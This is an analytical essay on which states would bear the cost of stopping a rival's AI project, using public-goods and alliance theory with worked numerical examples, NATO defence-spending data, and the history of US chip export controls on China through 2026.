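# Which states would pay to stop a rival's AI project

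## Why stopping a rival AI project raises the question of who pays

Several countries and their companies are building increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI), and some openly aim at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. A state that reached it alone, or got well ahead, might be able to disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them. A rival AI project is an effort by another state, or by firms under it, to build AI strong enough to threaten other states' security. States that fear such a project can refuse to sell it chips, sabotage its data centres, bomb them, or threaten to do any of this. "Stopping" covers all of these, whether the aim is to end the project or only to delay it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, great powers would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage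 them.

A state that stops a rival's AI project may lose sales or aircraft, or spend years on intelligence work, and it risks retaliation, which could range from a trade embargo to a war. But every state the project threatened benefits, including those that did nothing. So each threatened state has reason to want the project stopped and to hope that another state will do it.

### Public goods and waiting

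The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined a public good as one that cannot feasibly be withheld from the other members of a group once one member has it. National defence is the standard example, since an army that protects one household in a city protects the neighbours too. Someone who enjoys such a good while leaving others to pay for it is free-riding. A good is public only relative to some group, and Olson noted that one country's military spending can be a "public bad" for another. Halting an AI project is likewise a public good for the states that feared it and a loss for the state that was building it. A state that stops the project by wrecking a rival's data centre cannot withhold the benefit from the other states that feared it, even if they did not help.

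Inside a country, the government deals with free riders by taxing them. Olson observed that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism. No one can tax states in this way. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, lists nuclear non-proliferation, along with action on climate change and disease eradication, among the goods that are hard to supply because the world has 192 states and no world government.

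*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes a game in which two identical states each choose whether to spend 2 on a good. If only one spends, both get a benefit of 3, so the payer comes out 1 ahead and the other state 3 ahead. If both spend, each comes out 2 ahead. If neither does, nobody gets anything. Each state would rather pay than go without, but would much rather the other paid. Game theorists call this Chicken. It has two stable outcomes in which one state pays alone, and the game gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If the states cannot agree on who pays and each in effect tosses a coin (the only equilibrium that treats them alike), then a quarter of the time neither pays, and both go without a good that either would have bought alone.

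When there are more players and one contributor is still enough, the game becomes the volunteer's dilemma. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes the literature's finding that, in equilibrium, adding players makes each one less likely to act and, more surprisingly, makes it less likely that anyone acts. Experiments have found the first effect but mostly not the second. Governments may not behave like laboratory subjects, but these results give some reason to doubt that a good is less likely to be provided when more states want it.

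### Olson's groups

In these games everyone gains equally. Olson's own account of who pays starts from the fact that members of a group usually do not. Let V be what the good is worth to the whole group, C what it costs, and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one particular member. That member does better by paying the entire bill than by going without whenever

F > C / V

which, after multiplying both sides by V, says only that the member's own gain exceeds the whole cost. If stopping a project is worth 1,000 to all the threatened states together and costs 100, any state with more than a tenth of the total gain should be willing to pay for all of it.

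Olson called a group with at least one such member *privileged*, and presumed that it would get its good even without agreement or organisation. In an *intermediate* group, no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but the members are few enough to notice whether each is doing its part. Such a group may or may not get the good, and it needs some coordination to do so. A *latent* group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to any other, so nobody reacts when a member holds back. It gets nothing unless somebody adds a selective incentive, which is a reward for contributors or a punishment for the rest.

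A handful of states hold most of the world's wealth and weapons, and one state with enough at stake makes the whole group privileged. The number of governments, nearly two hundred, is therefore misleading if it suggests a latent group. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, adds that relatively large actors have more reason both to organise the supply of a collective good and to pay for it.

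The large member still bears a share of the burden out of proportion to its benefit, because once it has provided as much of the good as it wants for itself, nobody else has a reason to provide more. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. The group also ends up with less of the good than would be best for all of them together. Bargaining does not help much. The large member can threaten to cut its own effort unless the small ones do more, but they know the cut would hurt it more than them.

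"Presumed" is also weaker than "certain." Olson conceded in a footnote that a privileged group can fail if every member would pay alone when pressed, but each holds out in the mistaken belief that another will pay. He thought it unlikely that they would all keep making this mistake permanently. That is reasonable for a lasting good such as a lighthouse, but with an AI project there may not be time to correct the mistake. States that wait two years to learn that nobody else was going to act may by then face a finished system.

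### Hegemons, and what could replace them

In the 1970s scholars of international relations applied the idea of a privileged group to the whole world. Hegemonic stability theory holds that international public goods are reliably supplied only when a hegemon, a state much stronger than all others in the system, pays for them or forces others to. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger had concluded from the Great Depression that a stable world economy needs exactly one stabiliser. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) traces the theory to his argument and to two historical cases, late Victorian Britain and mid-twentieth-century America. *International Political Economy* (Cohen 2008) links the theory's appeal in American universities to the sense at the time that American dominance was slipping. If the theory is right about AI, dangerous projects will be stopped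 while there is a hegemon, and otherwise will go ahead.

That definition contains an "or", and Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, showed that it covers two different theories. In the benevolent strand the hegemon pays and other states free-ride, while in the coercive strand the hegemon makes them pay. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, describes the political scientist Robert Gilpin's coercive hegemon as something close to a government that taxes weaker states for the goods it supplies and skews the benefits in its own favor. A dangerous project might end in either case, but different states would pay for stopping it. Lanoszka also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the two strands, since a weak state that consents to a much stronger one's plan may have had no other option. For example, it would be hard to say whether an ally that joined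 an embargo after a quiet warning had been coerced.

Snidal's main objection applies to both strands. Each holds only if the good in question is public and collective action among states is impossible. The second assumption is probably false. Two or three large states may gain enough between them to cover the whole cost and still come out ahead, even if every other state free-rides. The smallest such set of states is the *k-group*, and a privileged group is the special case in which k equals one. When a hegemon declines, k may rise to two or three without the good disappearing. In Snidal's models, the result can even be better in total and more fairly distributed than at the height of the hegemon's power. The intuition is that middling states start to contribute once they can no longer count on the hegemon.

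Other modellers have mostly agreed with Snidal's conclusion. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) thought his argument for it was ill-founded, but they built a different model that reaches the same conclusion. Stone and colleagues modelled states that interact repeatedly rather than once, and found that participation generally rises as a hegemon weakens. In their model, a very large leading state forms a small coalition whose members each contribute a lot, while a smaller leader forms a broader one whose members each contribute little.

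Replacing one payer with several brings back the problem of deciding who pays. Hausken and Plumper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, accept that a few joint leaders can stand in for a hegemon, but point out that more than one set of states could usually do this. The states prefer different sets, so they come into conflict over which of them will pay.

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, partly defended the theory. Gowa argued that the critics had overstated their case, because the assumptions they attacked represent real barriers to cooperation. What one state should do depends on what the others do, and states know too little about each other. A hegemon that pays alone avoids both barriers, but a k-group has to overcome them. Gowa still thought the theory had a serious flaw because it neglects politics among states with no authority above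 them. States can in principle strike a bargain that makes each better off without changing the balance of power between them, but Gowa thought the conditions for one were very hard to meet. The same worry applies to AI, because two states that join to stop a third one's project probably have projects of their own, and each may later threaten the other.

The theory has not done well as an account of history. Stone and colleagues call it "rather thoroughly discredited" and cite mixed results from tests on trade. Russett (1985), in *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony*, objected that much of what the United States supplied as hegemon was private gain for itself, not a collective good. If so, American behaviour after 1945 is weak evidence that hegemons pay for others' benefit, and better evidence that states pay when they get something others do not.

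### The most threatened state

In Olson's model, a member's "size" is the extent to which it benefits from the good, so the owner of a vast estate counts as larger than a cottager when the good is a cut in property taxes. For security goods, the benefit depends on exposure, which is how much a state would lose if the rival project succeeded. A small state can be highly exposed, so the member that gains most may not be the biggest in the ordinary sense.

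The standard account of exposure comes from the political scientist Stephen Walt, who argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states band together against threats and not simply against power. He drew on diplomatic history and a detailed study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. The encyclopedia article *Balance of threat* lists his four sources of threat: a state's aggregate power (including its population and economy), geographic proximity, offensive capability, and hostile intentions. On this view, a government may worry less about a powerful but distant state with which it has no dispute than about a moderately powerful neighbour that has missiles and a grievance.

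This implies instead that the most exposed state pays, whatever its size. But exposure alone cannot be enough to make a state act. Walt expected very weak states to bandwagon, which means siding with the threatening state for their own protection. The neighbour that would lose most from a project's success is also often the easiest to retaliate against. Some neighbours are frontline states, which would be hit first whoever carried out the attack.

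### One sufficient effort, or everyone's

States' efforts can combine in different ways. Arce and Sandler start from a distinction that the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in 1983. With a *best-shot* good, the largest single effort determines how much of the good everyone gets, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine. With a *weakest-link* good, the smallest effort does. Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the others are. Most real cases are milder versions, in which the largest or smallest effort matters most but the others still count.

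*Resources* gives the purest best-shot case, an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. One competent effort would deflect it, and *Resources* expresses confidence that somebody would pay for it because the incentive is so strong. An air strike on a data centre is also a best-shot case, since a second successful strike on the same building adds little. Unlike deflecting an asteroid, however, a strike could provoke retaliation.

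Arce and Sandler class the promotion of nuclear non-proliferation among the milder best-shot goods. In their numerical example of such goods, if one state, the leader, contributes two units and its partner none, the leader nets 3 and the partner 7. If the partner adds one unit, the leader nets 5 and the partner still nets 7, so helping benefits the leader and leaves the partner no worse off. The example doesn't determine which of two identical states should lead, a difficulty that Arce and Sandler, after the philosopher Brian Skyrms, call the curse of symmetry.

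Export controls are more like the dike. If three countries make a component that the project needs and one keeps selling it, the other two have given up their sales for very little. Arce and Sandler class treaty enforcement, including efforts against smuggling, as a "weaker-link" good, a milder form in which the smallest effort matters most but larger efforts by others may still add something. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) sets out the payoffs for a group in which at least k players must act. If too few do, everybody suffers the loss, and those who acted also lose what they put in. Doubt about the others may therefore keep a state from acting, whereas a state that could do the job alone holds back because it trusts them to do it.

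### When a state acts

A single rule can hold most of these ideas, and it fits a bombed reactor as well as a ban on chip sales, so that one can compare the two. A state acts when

(1 − w)qb + g > c + r

Here b is what the state would lose if the project succeeded, q is the chance that the action works, and w is the chance that another state would act instead. The private gain from acting is g, the direct cost is c, and the harm from retaliation is r. The values of b, g, c and r are in the same units, and only their relative sizes matter.

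The rule comes from comparing acting with waiting. A state that acts still faces the loss b with probability 1 − q, gains g, and incurs c + r. If it waits, it incurs neither c nor r, and someone else acts with probability w and has the same chance q of success, so its expected loss is (1 − wq)b. The advantage of acting over waiting is therefore (1 − w)qb + g − c − r, which is positive exactly when the rule holds.

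If b = 100, q = 0.5, g = 5, c = 30 and r = 20, the right side is 50. If no other state would act, w is 0, the left side is 50 + 5 = 55, and the state acts. If there is an even chance that another state would act, w is 0.5, the left side falls to 25 + 5 = 30, and the state waits. The state stops being willing to act as soon as w reaches 0.1.

A state facing these numbers would act if it were certain that no other state would. The volunteer's dilemma appears again if several identical states face the same numbers and each acts just often enough to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting. With two states, each acts 10 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one acts is 19 per cent. With five, each acts about 2.6 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one acts falls to about 12 per cent.

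The theories differ in which term they emphasize. Setting w and g to zero leaves Olson's condition for a privileged group, with the benefit discounted for possible failure and retaliation counted as a cost. A benevolent hegemon is a state with a large b that expects no one else to step in. A coercive hegemon punishes other states for holding back or rewards them for joining, and either has the same effect on their decisions as a higher g. Walt's sources of threat mainly affect b, though proximity can also raise r. The private gain g does not shrink as w rises, because a state gets it only by acting itself. In the example with w = 0.5, doubling g from 5 to 10 would not make the state act, but a g above 25 would, and a g above 50 would make it act even if it were certain that another state would step in. Economists call an action that yields both a public good and a private gain a *joint product*.

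The rule simplifies by allowing only one attempt, so no state can watch another fail and then try, and no state has to strike again three years later because the first strike only delayed the project. It also assumes that all states are equally skilled, but a state that expects the others to fail has less reason to wait for them than the rule implies. Its most doubtful assumption is that only the state that acts suffers retaliation. A frontline state may suffer r when another state attacks, and if its r is larger than qb, it would prefer that nobody attacked.

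### Five unequal states

The rule applies to one state at a time, but a k-group needs several. Suppose five states, A to E, would lose 120, 80, 60, 40 and 20 if a rival project succeeded. Suppose also that an attempt to stop it works half the time, no state has a private gain, and no state expects an outsider to act. The attempt is then worth 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10 to them, or 160 in all. The states can split the total price, c + r, however they like.

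| Price of stopping (c + r) | Smallest set of states that gains by paying |
|---|---|
| 50 | A alone |
| 80 | A and B, or A and C |
| 120 | A, B and C |
| 170 | None |

At a price of 50 the group is privileged, because A gains 60 and would still come out ahead if it paid for everything. If the target then acquires the means to retaliate harder, the price rises to 80. No state's exposure has changed, and the attempt is still worth twice its price to the five states together, but no state will pay for it alone, so it takes a k-group of two. If A and B split the price in proportion to their gains, A pays 48 and B pays 32, which leaves them 12 and 8 ahead.

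B would do better to let C join A in paying. A and C together gain 90, enough to cover the price, and B would keep its whole gain of 40 without contributing. C can reason the same way about B. Even at the lower price of 50, payment is not certain, because A would hold back if it saw more than a one-in-six chance that B and C would pay together without it. Some burdens are also hard to share. Partners can divide a budget, but if a retaliatory strike hits one member's cities, the others can only promise to compensate it afterwards, and that member has to trust them to do so.

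## Defence spending in NATO: do large or threatened states pay more?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), founded in 1949, commits the United States, Canada and most of Europe to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Its main purpose was to deter the Soviet Union and is now to deter Russia, and each member benefits from that deterrence however much it spends on its own military. NATO (2026) publishes its members' military budgets back to 1949, so the alliance is one of the best-documented cases of states paying for shared security.

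In 1965 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, asked Olson and a younger economist, Richard Zeckhauser, to study the complaint, which American officials still make, that the allies were not spending enough. In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser (2015) recalls that they were supposed to find an argument that would get the allies to pay more. They concluded instead that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect, which disappointed their superiors.

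### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) assumes that each government weighs defence against everything else it could buy, and adds forces until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. Its allies' forces protect it for free, which is like a gift of income. A government usually spends part of such a gift on more security and the rest on other things, so its own defence budget falls as its allies' budgets rise. The alliance settles when no member wants to change its budget, given what the others are spending.

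They illustrated this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit of forces costs 10 in either country. When the two have D units between them, one more unit is worth 120/D to Big and 60/D to Little. On its own, Big would buy 12 units and Little would buy 6.

If Big and Little kept all these forces after becoming allies, they would have 18 units. Another unit would cost 10 but be worth only 6.7 to Big and 3.3 to Little, so both cut. Big stops cutting once the total is down to 12, but another unit is then worth only 5 to Little, so Little keeps cutting until it has no forces. Big now pays for all the alliance's forces and gets two-thirds of the benefit. The alliance also has too few forces, because a thirteenth unit would be worth about 15 to the two countries together, more than the 10 it would cost.

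Real alliances are less lopsided, because Little has saved enough money to afford some forces and Big's heavy spending makes it less willing to buy more. Even so, Olson and Zeckhauser showed that the two won't pay in proportion to their size. If Big is twice the size of Little, with the same income per head and the same tastes, and each spends the same share of its income, an extra unit of forces is still worth twice as much to Big as to Little but costs both the same. Either Big will want to add forces or Little will want to cut them.

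The model allows one exception. In a major war, or when a country feels extremely insecure, it may put the whole "gift" into more defence and cut nothing. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces joined it in large numbers.

Olson and Zeckhauser, like Olson's book, use "larger" for the ally that values the good more, so a state on the enemy's border can count as larger than a distant one with the same income. Size in their model can therefore reflect threat as well as income. The choice between economic size and threat arises when researchers measure how much each ally values defence, and Olson and Zeckhauser used national income.

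### The 1964 budgets

"An Economic Theory of Alliances" (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) ranks 14 NATO members, all but Iceland, by gross national product (GNP, a measure of national income) and by the percentage of it that each spent on defence in 1964. It compares the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.49, significant at the 5 per cent level on a one-tailed test, meaning that if the rankings were unrelated, one that high would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7 per cent. Figures for 1960 gave a stronger correlation, 0.635.

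With so few countries, a single one can change the result substantially. Leaving out the United States lowers the correlation in the 1964 table to 0.36, which is too weak to pass the same test. The correlation rises to 0.73 if Portugal is left out instead.

Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 and the second-highest spending, at 7.7 per cent. It was fighting to keep its African colonies. Olson and Zeckhauser used its troops in Angola as their example of forces that serve a purely national goal, even if they also strengthen the alliance. Zeckhauser later gave the colonies as the reason for Portugal's high spending.

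Exposure to the Soviet Union would not have predicted the 1964 ranking much better. Turkey and Norway were the only members that shared a land border with it. Turkey spent the fifth-highest percentage on defence, well above what its income would suggest, but Norway spent only the eleventh-highest.

Better evidence for the mechanism comes from a small part of NATO's costs. The members pay for shared depots and pipelines by percentages negotiated in advance, so each pays only a fraction of the cost of every addition. In the example above, if Big paid two-thirds of the price of each unit and Little one-third, both would want 18 units, which is also the best number for the two together. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected that the large allies would not bear a disproportionate share of these costs. In the 1960 figures the pattern was reversed, with a correlation of −0.54 between national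 income and the share of it spent on this infrastructure. Relative to income, Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States.

Cost-sharing may not be the whole explanation, since the depots and pipelines stood in continental Europe and earned the host countries foreign currency. But NATO still divides its common costs by formula. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), puts the alliance's common funds at about €4.6 billion in 2025 and the American contribution at 14.9 per cent. That year the United States accounted for about 60 per cent of the allies' combined defence spending, which is not set by such a formula.

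### Gains that allies cannot share

Portugal was an extreme case, but most armies do some things that help their own country and not its allies. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore concluded that some quarrelling can leave an alliance better armed, because allies that distrust one another keep larger forces.

From the 1970s the economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors built a model around these private gains, treating defence as a joint product. A tank regiment helps to deter an invader, which benefits every ally. It also protects the border where it is stationed, which mainly benefits the country behind that border, and that country's government can use the regiment after a flood or against a rebellion. In the model, small countries free-ride on large ones when almost none of the total benefit is private, as in Olson and Zeckhauser. Free-riding declines as the private share rises, and when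 almost all of the benefit is private, each country buys defence much as it would buy anything else.

Suppose that Little Atlantis gets an extra 6 from each of the first two units it fields, because they guard its own coast. When the alliance has 12 units, each of those two is worth 5 + 6 = 11 to Little, more than the price, so it fields both. Big still wants 12 in all and cuts its own forces to 10. The alliance is no stronger than before, but Little now pays a sixth of the cost instead of nothing. With larger private gains, the alliance's total forces would rise too.

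Until the 1960s NATO relied heavily on the threat of an American nuclear attack in answer to a Soviet invasion, and that threat covered all its members at once. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", under which it would first try to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces. A division in Norway cannot defend Italy at the same time, so more of the benefit now went to the country where the forces were stationed. If Sandler was right, this should have weakened the link between a country's size and its defence burden. Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that the correlation was significant up to the mid-1960s and then faded. The timing fits, but American spending also fell after the Vietnam War, so the new strategy may not have been the only cause.

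The link between the size of an ally's economy and the percentage of it spent on defence has not come back. Repeating the 1964 test with figures from NATO's annual report of March 2026, for the 27 countries that belonged to the alliance in 2014 and had armed forces, gives a correlation of 0.29 for 2014, slightly too weak to be statistically significant, and almost no correlation (−0.07) for 2025.

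### Distance from Russia

Exposure to threat predicts allies' defence spending much better than size does, at least since 2014. The table gives NATO's figures for defence spending as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP) in four allies that border Russia, four that are far from it, and the four largest economies. The 2025 figures are estimates.

| Ally | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
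| Poland | 1.86 | 2.19 | 3.76 | 4.30 |
| Lithuania | 0.88 | 1.95 | 3.07 | 4.00 |
| Latvia | 0.97 | 2.16 | 3.30 | 3.74 |
| Estonia | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.31 | 3.42 |
| Spain | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Portugal | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| Belgium | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 2.00 |
| Canada | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| United States | 3.71 | 3.47 | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| Germany | 1.16 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.39 |
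| United Kingdom | 2.13 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| France | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.04 | 2.05 |

Governments had set most of their 2014 budgets before Russia annexed Crimea that March, so the first column roughly shows what the allies spent before the threat returned. Living next to Russia made no consistent difference then. Estonia and Poland spent nearly 2 per cent, but Latvia and Lithuania spent less than Canada. These governments have since changed their beliefs about Russia's intentions, one of Walt's four sources of threat, while their distance from Russia has stayed the same.

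In 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all four neighbours were spending more than 3 per cent of GDP on defence, while none of the four distant allies had reached 1.6. The gap is still growing. *Defence Spending* (2026), a review by the Estonian think tank ICDS of figures NATO released in July, gives 2026 estimates of 5.33 per cent for Lithuania, 5.11 for Estonia, 4.92 for Latvia and 4.68 for Poland. *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026), from the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, lists the United States at 3.17, Germany at 2.69, the United Kingdom at 2.56 and France at 2.2.

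Distance from Russia is only a rough measure of how threatened a member is. Hungary and Slovakia border Ukraine, but their governments were on better terms with Moscow than most other members' were, and in 2025 they spent just over 2 per cent of GDP. Greece is a long way from Russia and will spend 3.65 per cent in 2026, more than the United States. The usual explanation is its old dispute with Türkiye, a fellow member, which is the kind of quarrel Olson and Zeckhauser had in mind.

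The simplest version of their model does not explain why small countries next to Russia spend money on defence. Lithuania's defence budget in 2025 was about 0.4 per cent of the American one, too small to make much difference to the alliance's total strength, so under the model it should spend nothing, like Little Atlantis. Lithuania may be so insecure that the wartime exception applies. In Sandler's model, it also has a reason to spend because its troops defend Lithuania first. The government may also doubt that allied help would arrive in time.

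The largest ally still pays a bigger share of NATO's defence spending than its share of the allies' combined GDP, and so do the most threatened allies. In 2025 the United States had about 52 per cent of the GDP and paid about 60 per cent of the spending. Poland and the three Baltic states, the most threatened allies, had 2.1 per cent of the GDP and paid 3.1 per cent of the spending. All the others together had 46 per cent and paid 37 per cent. However, the American budget also buys forces for Asia and the Middle East, so not all of it should be counted as a contribution to Europe's defence.

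### Threat, targets and American pressure

The allies' spending commitments changed after 2014, as well as the threat. That year their leaders pledged to aim for 2 per cent of GDP, a guideline their defence ministers had first agreed in 2006. They made 2 per cent a minimum in 2023. At The Hague in 2025, under pressure from President Donald Trump, they promised 5 per cent by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for related spending such as protecting infrastructure. Spain obtained an exemption.

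The timing of the increases helps to separate, crudely, the effect of exposure to Russia from that of the 2 per cent target. Between 2014 and 2024, average spending in Poland and the Baltic states rose by nearly 2 percentage points, to well over the target, while in Spain, Portugal, Belgium and Canada it rose by less than 0.4 points and stayed below it. Exposure can explain that difference, but the target cannot, because it was the same for every ally. From 2024 to 2025 alone, the average rose by about 0.5 points in Poland and the Baltic states and by about 0.6 in the four distant allies. The distant allies' increase came without any change in their distance from Russia, and all four reached exactly 2.00 per cent, as one would expect if they were spending to meet the target.

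Pressure, then, seems to raise reluctant allies' spending to the agreed level, while fear leads others to spend well above it. Some of the compliance was also weak. More than four-fifths of Belgium's increase in 2025 fell into a residual category that covers operations, maintenance and spending not yet assigned to any heading, so it's hard to tell how much extra defence it bought. NATO's March estimates had every ally with armed forces at 2 per cent or more, but ICDS reports revised figures, based on actual spending rather than plans, of 1.86 per cent for Czechia, 1.57 for Slovenia and 1.48 for Albania.

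Zeckhauser expected the largest member's appeals to work best when the sums were small. A rise from 1.4 to 2 per cent of GDP is modest compared with a rise from 2 to 3.5 per cent, which Spain has already refused.

American pressure can raise allies' defence spending in two ways, which are hard to tell apart from budgets alone. The United States can reward allies that spend more on defence and punish those that do not, as a coercive hegemon would. It can also make allies doubt that it will defend them, which lowers w, the chance that another state will act, in the first section's decision rule. In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised allies that had no credible plan to reach the new targets and, as CSIS notes, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe in the same speech. The Lithuanian or Polish government could take this as a threat of punishment or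 as evidence that the United States may not defend it, and would have reason to spend more either way. Some of the recent rise in spending by Russia's neighbours may therefore reflect less trust in the United States as well as more fear of Russia.

### From budgets to acts of enforcement

Budgets are a much easier kind of contribution than an attack on another country's laboratories or data centres. A government can add a tenth of a per cent, see what its allies do, and adjust the figure next year. It keeps the forces it has paid for and can use them for its own purposes, and much of the money goes to its own soldiers. NATO's definition of defence spending even includes military pensions. The private gain g is therefore large. Retaliation, r, is usually close to zero, because countries rarely attack a neighbour for raising an extra brigade. A strike or an act of sabotage may cost far less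 than a year's defence budget, but a state cannot carry out a tenth of it to see how the target reacts. (Export controls are somewhere in between, since a state can tighten them by degrees and its own firms may gain.)

An ally may thus spend heavily on defence and still stay out of a fight. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), the European members and Canada raised their core defence spending by nearly 20 per cent in 2025. According to Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026), Trump still complained at the Ankara summit in July 2026 that these allies had done little to help the American and Israeli action against Iran.

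Exposure to attack may make a state spend more on defence but less willing to support action against a rival's AI project. Lithuania spends heavily because it is one of the places Russia could attack first. The same risk would give it a strong reason to object to a strike on a Russian AI project.

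## American chip controls on China: what one state has paid to slow a rival's AI

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which computer chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. Developers train leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of these. The controls are the clearest case yet of a state bearing costs to slow another's AI, because a country that bans exports loses sales and gets only a slower rival in return, whereas defence spending buys forces that the country keeps.

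### From the 2022 rules to the 2026 rule

President Joe Biden's staff spent two years preparing the first controls. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), they thought America's lead in AI was at stake, and knew they would have to force allies to comply and might hurt Nvidia's sales. The political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman writes in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) that the October 2022 rules contained hundreds of pages of technical thresholds. Biden's officials updated the rules in 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 they added the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced chips.

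Donald Trump's second administration first tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the existing limits. In May it said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell the H20 and a similar chip to China, provided that 15 per cent of the revenue went to the US government. On 8 December, as FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes, Trump allowed sales to China of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, began to judge licence applications for advanced chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

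Beijing did not take up the American offer to sell H200 chips. China's internet regulator had been telling companies not to buy Nvidia chips even before the H200 was on sale, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* noted in September 2025. By May 2026 no H200s had reportedly reached China because the Chinese authorities were restricting purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* (2026). In the DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a dispute inside the Chinese government. China's AI firms wanted the computing power, while security officials feared deeper dependence on American technology.

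The United States tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026. Chinese firms that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 760 H200 chips provide. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials think buyers there might pass them on.

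BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) links the rule's timing to the Democrats' victory in the 3 November midterms and to leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

### Who has paid

American chipmakers have paid most directly, through lost sales, but the amount is hard to estimate. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, former US ambassador Michael McFaul (2026) estimates that a full break with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in American sales over a decade. The chip controls cover only a small part of that trade, so their cost must be far lower. Some of Nvidia's lost sales also don't count as an American sacrifice, because Beijing stopped the H200 sales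 in 2026.

These losses fall on a few companies, which can lobby against the controls. According to Bauerle Danzman, Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. Export controls may be harder to sustain than military spending, because chipmakers have good reason to oppose them, whereas defence firms lobby for larger military budgets.

Administering the controls has cost less money but taken officials a good deal of work. BIS issued over 100 more rules under Biden than in Trump's first term, and chips still reached Chinese firms through smugglers and rented data centres. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026, after reportedly delaying Megaspeed's listing for months.

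Export controls, like Hirshleifer's dike, are only as strong as their weakest part, so the United States also needed help from its allies. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and Japanese firms make other essential equipment. Nearly 30 per cent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers, and in April 2025 the Netherlands restricted more of these sales. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) points out that successive American governments used a lot of political capital to persuade these allies to accept the cost and Beijing's anger.

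The countries giving up sales therefore had to include every country that makes a part China cannot replace, even if it has little fear of Chinese AI. The Netherlands was not an obvious member of any k-group, and the United States had to press it to take part, as a coercive hegemon would. The United States then began allowing sales of its own chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, while still expecting the Dutch and Japanese to turn customers away. Bauerle Danzman asks why they would continue to do so.

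Chinese retaliation may have done the United States the most harm. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes the restrictions as retaliation for the "affiliates rule", an American measure that extended existing bans to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. On 30 October 2025 the United States agreed to suspend the rule, and China agreed to pause its restrictions in return. The rule covered far more than AI chips, so only part of this harm resulted from the effort to slow Chinese AI. The threat of renewed restrictions still seems to have influenced American officials. In December, according to CSIS, the administration paused plans to sanction China over a large hacking campaign, partly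 for fear of upsetting the trade deal.

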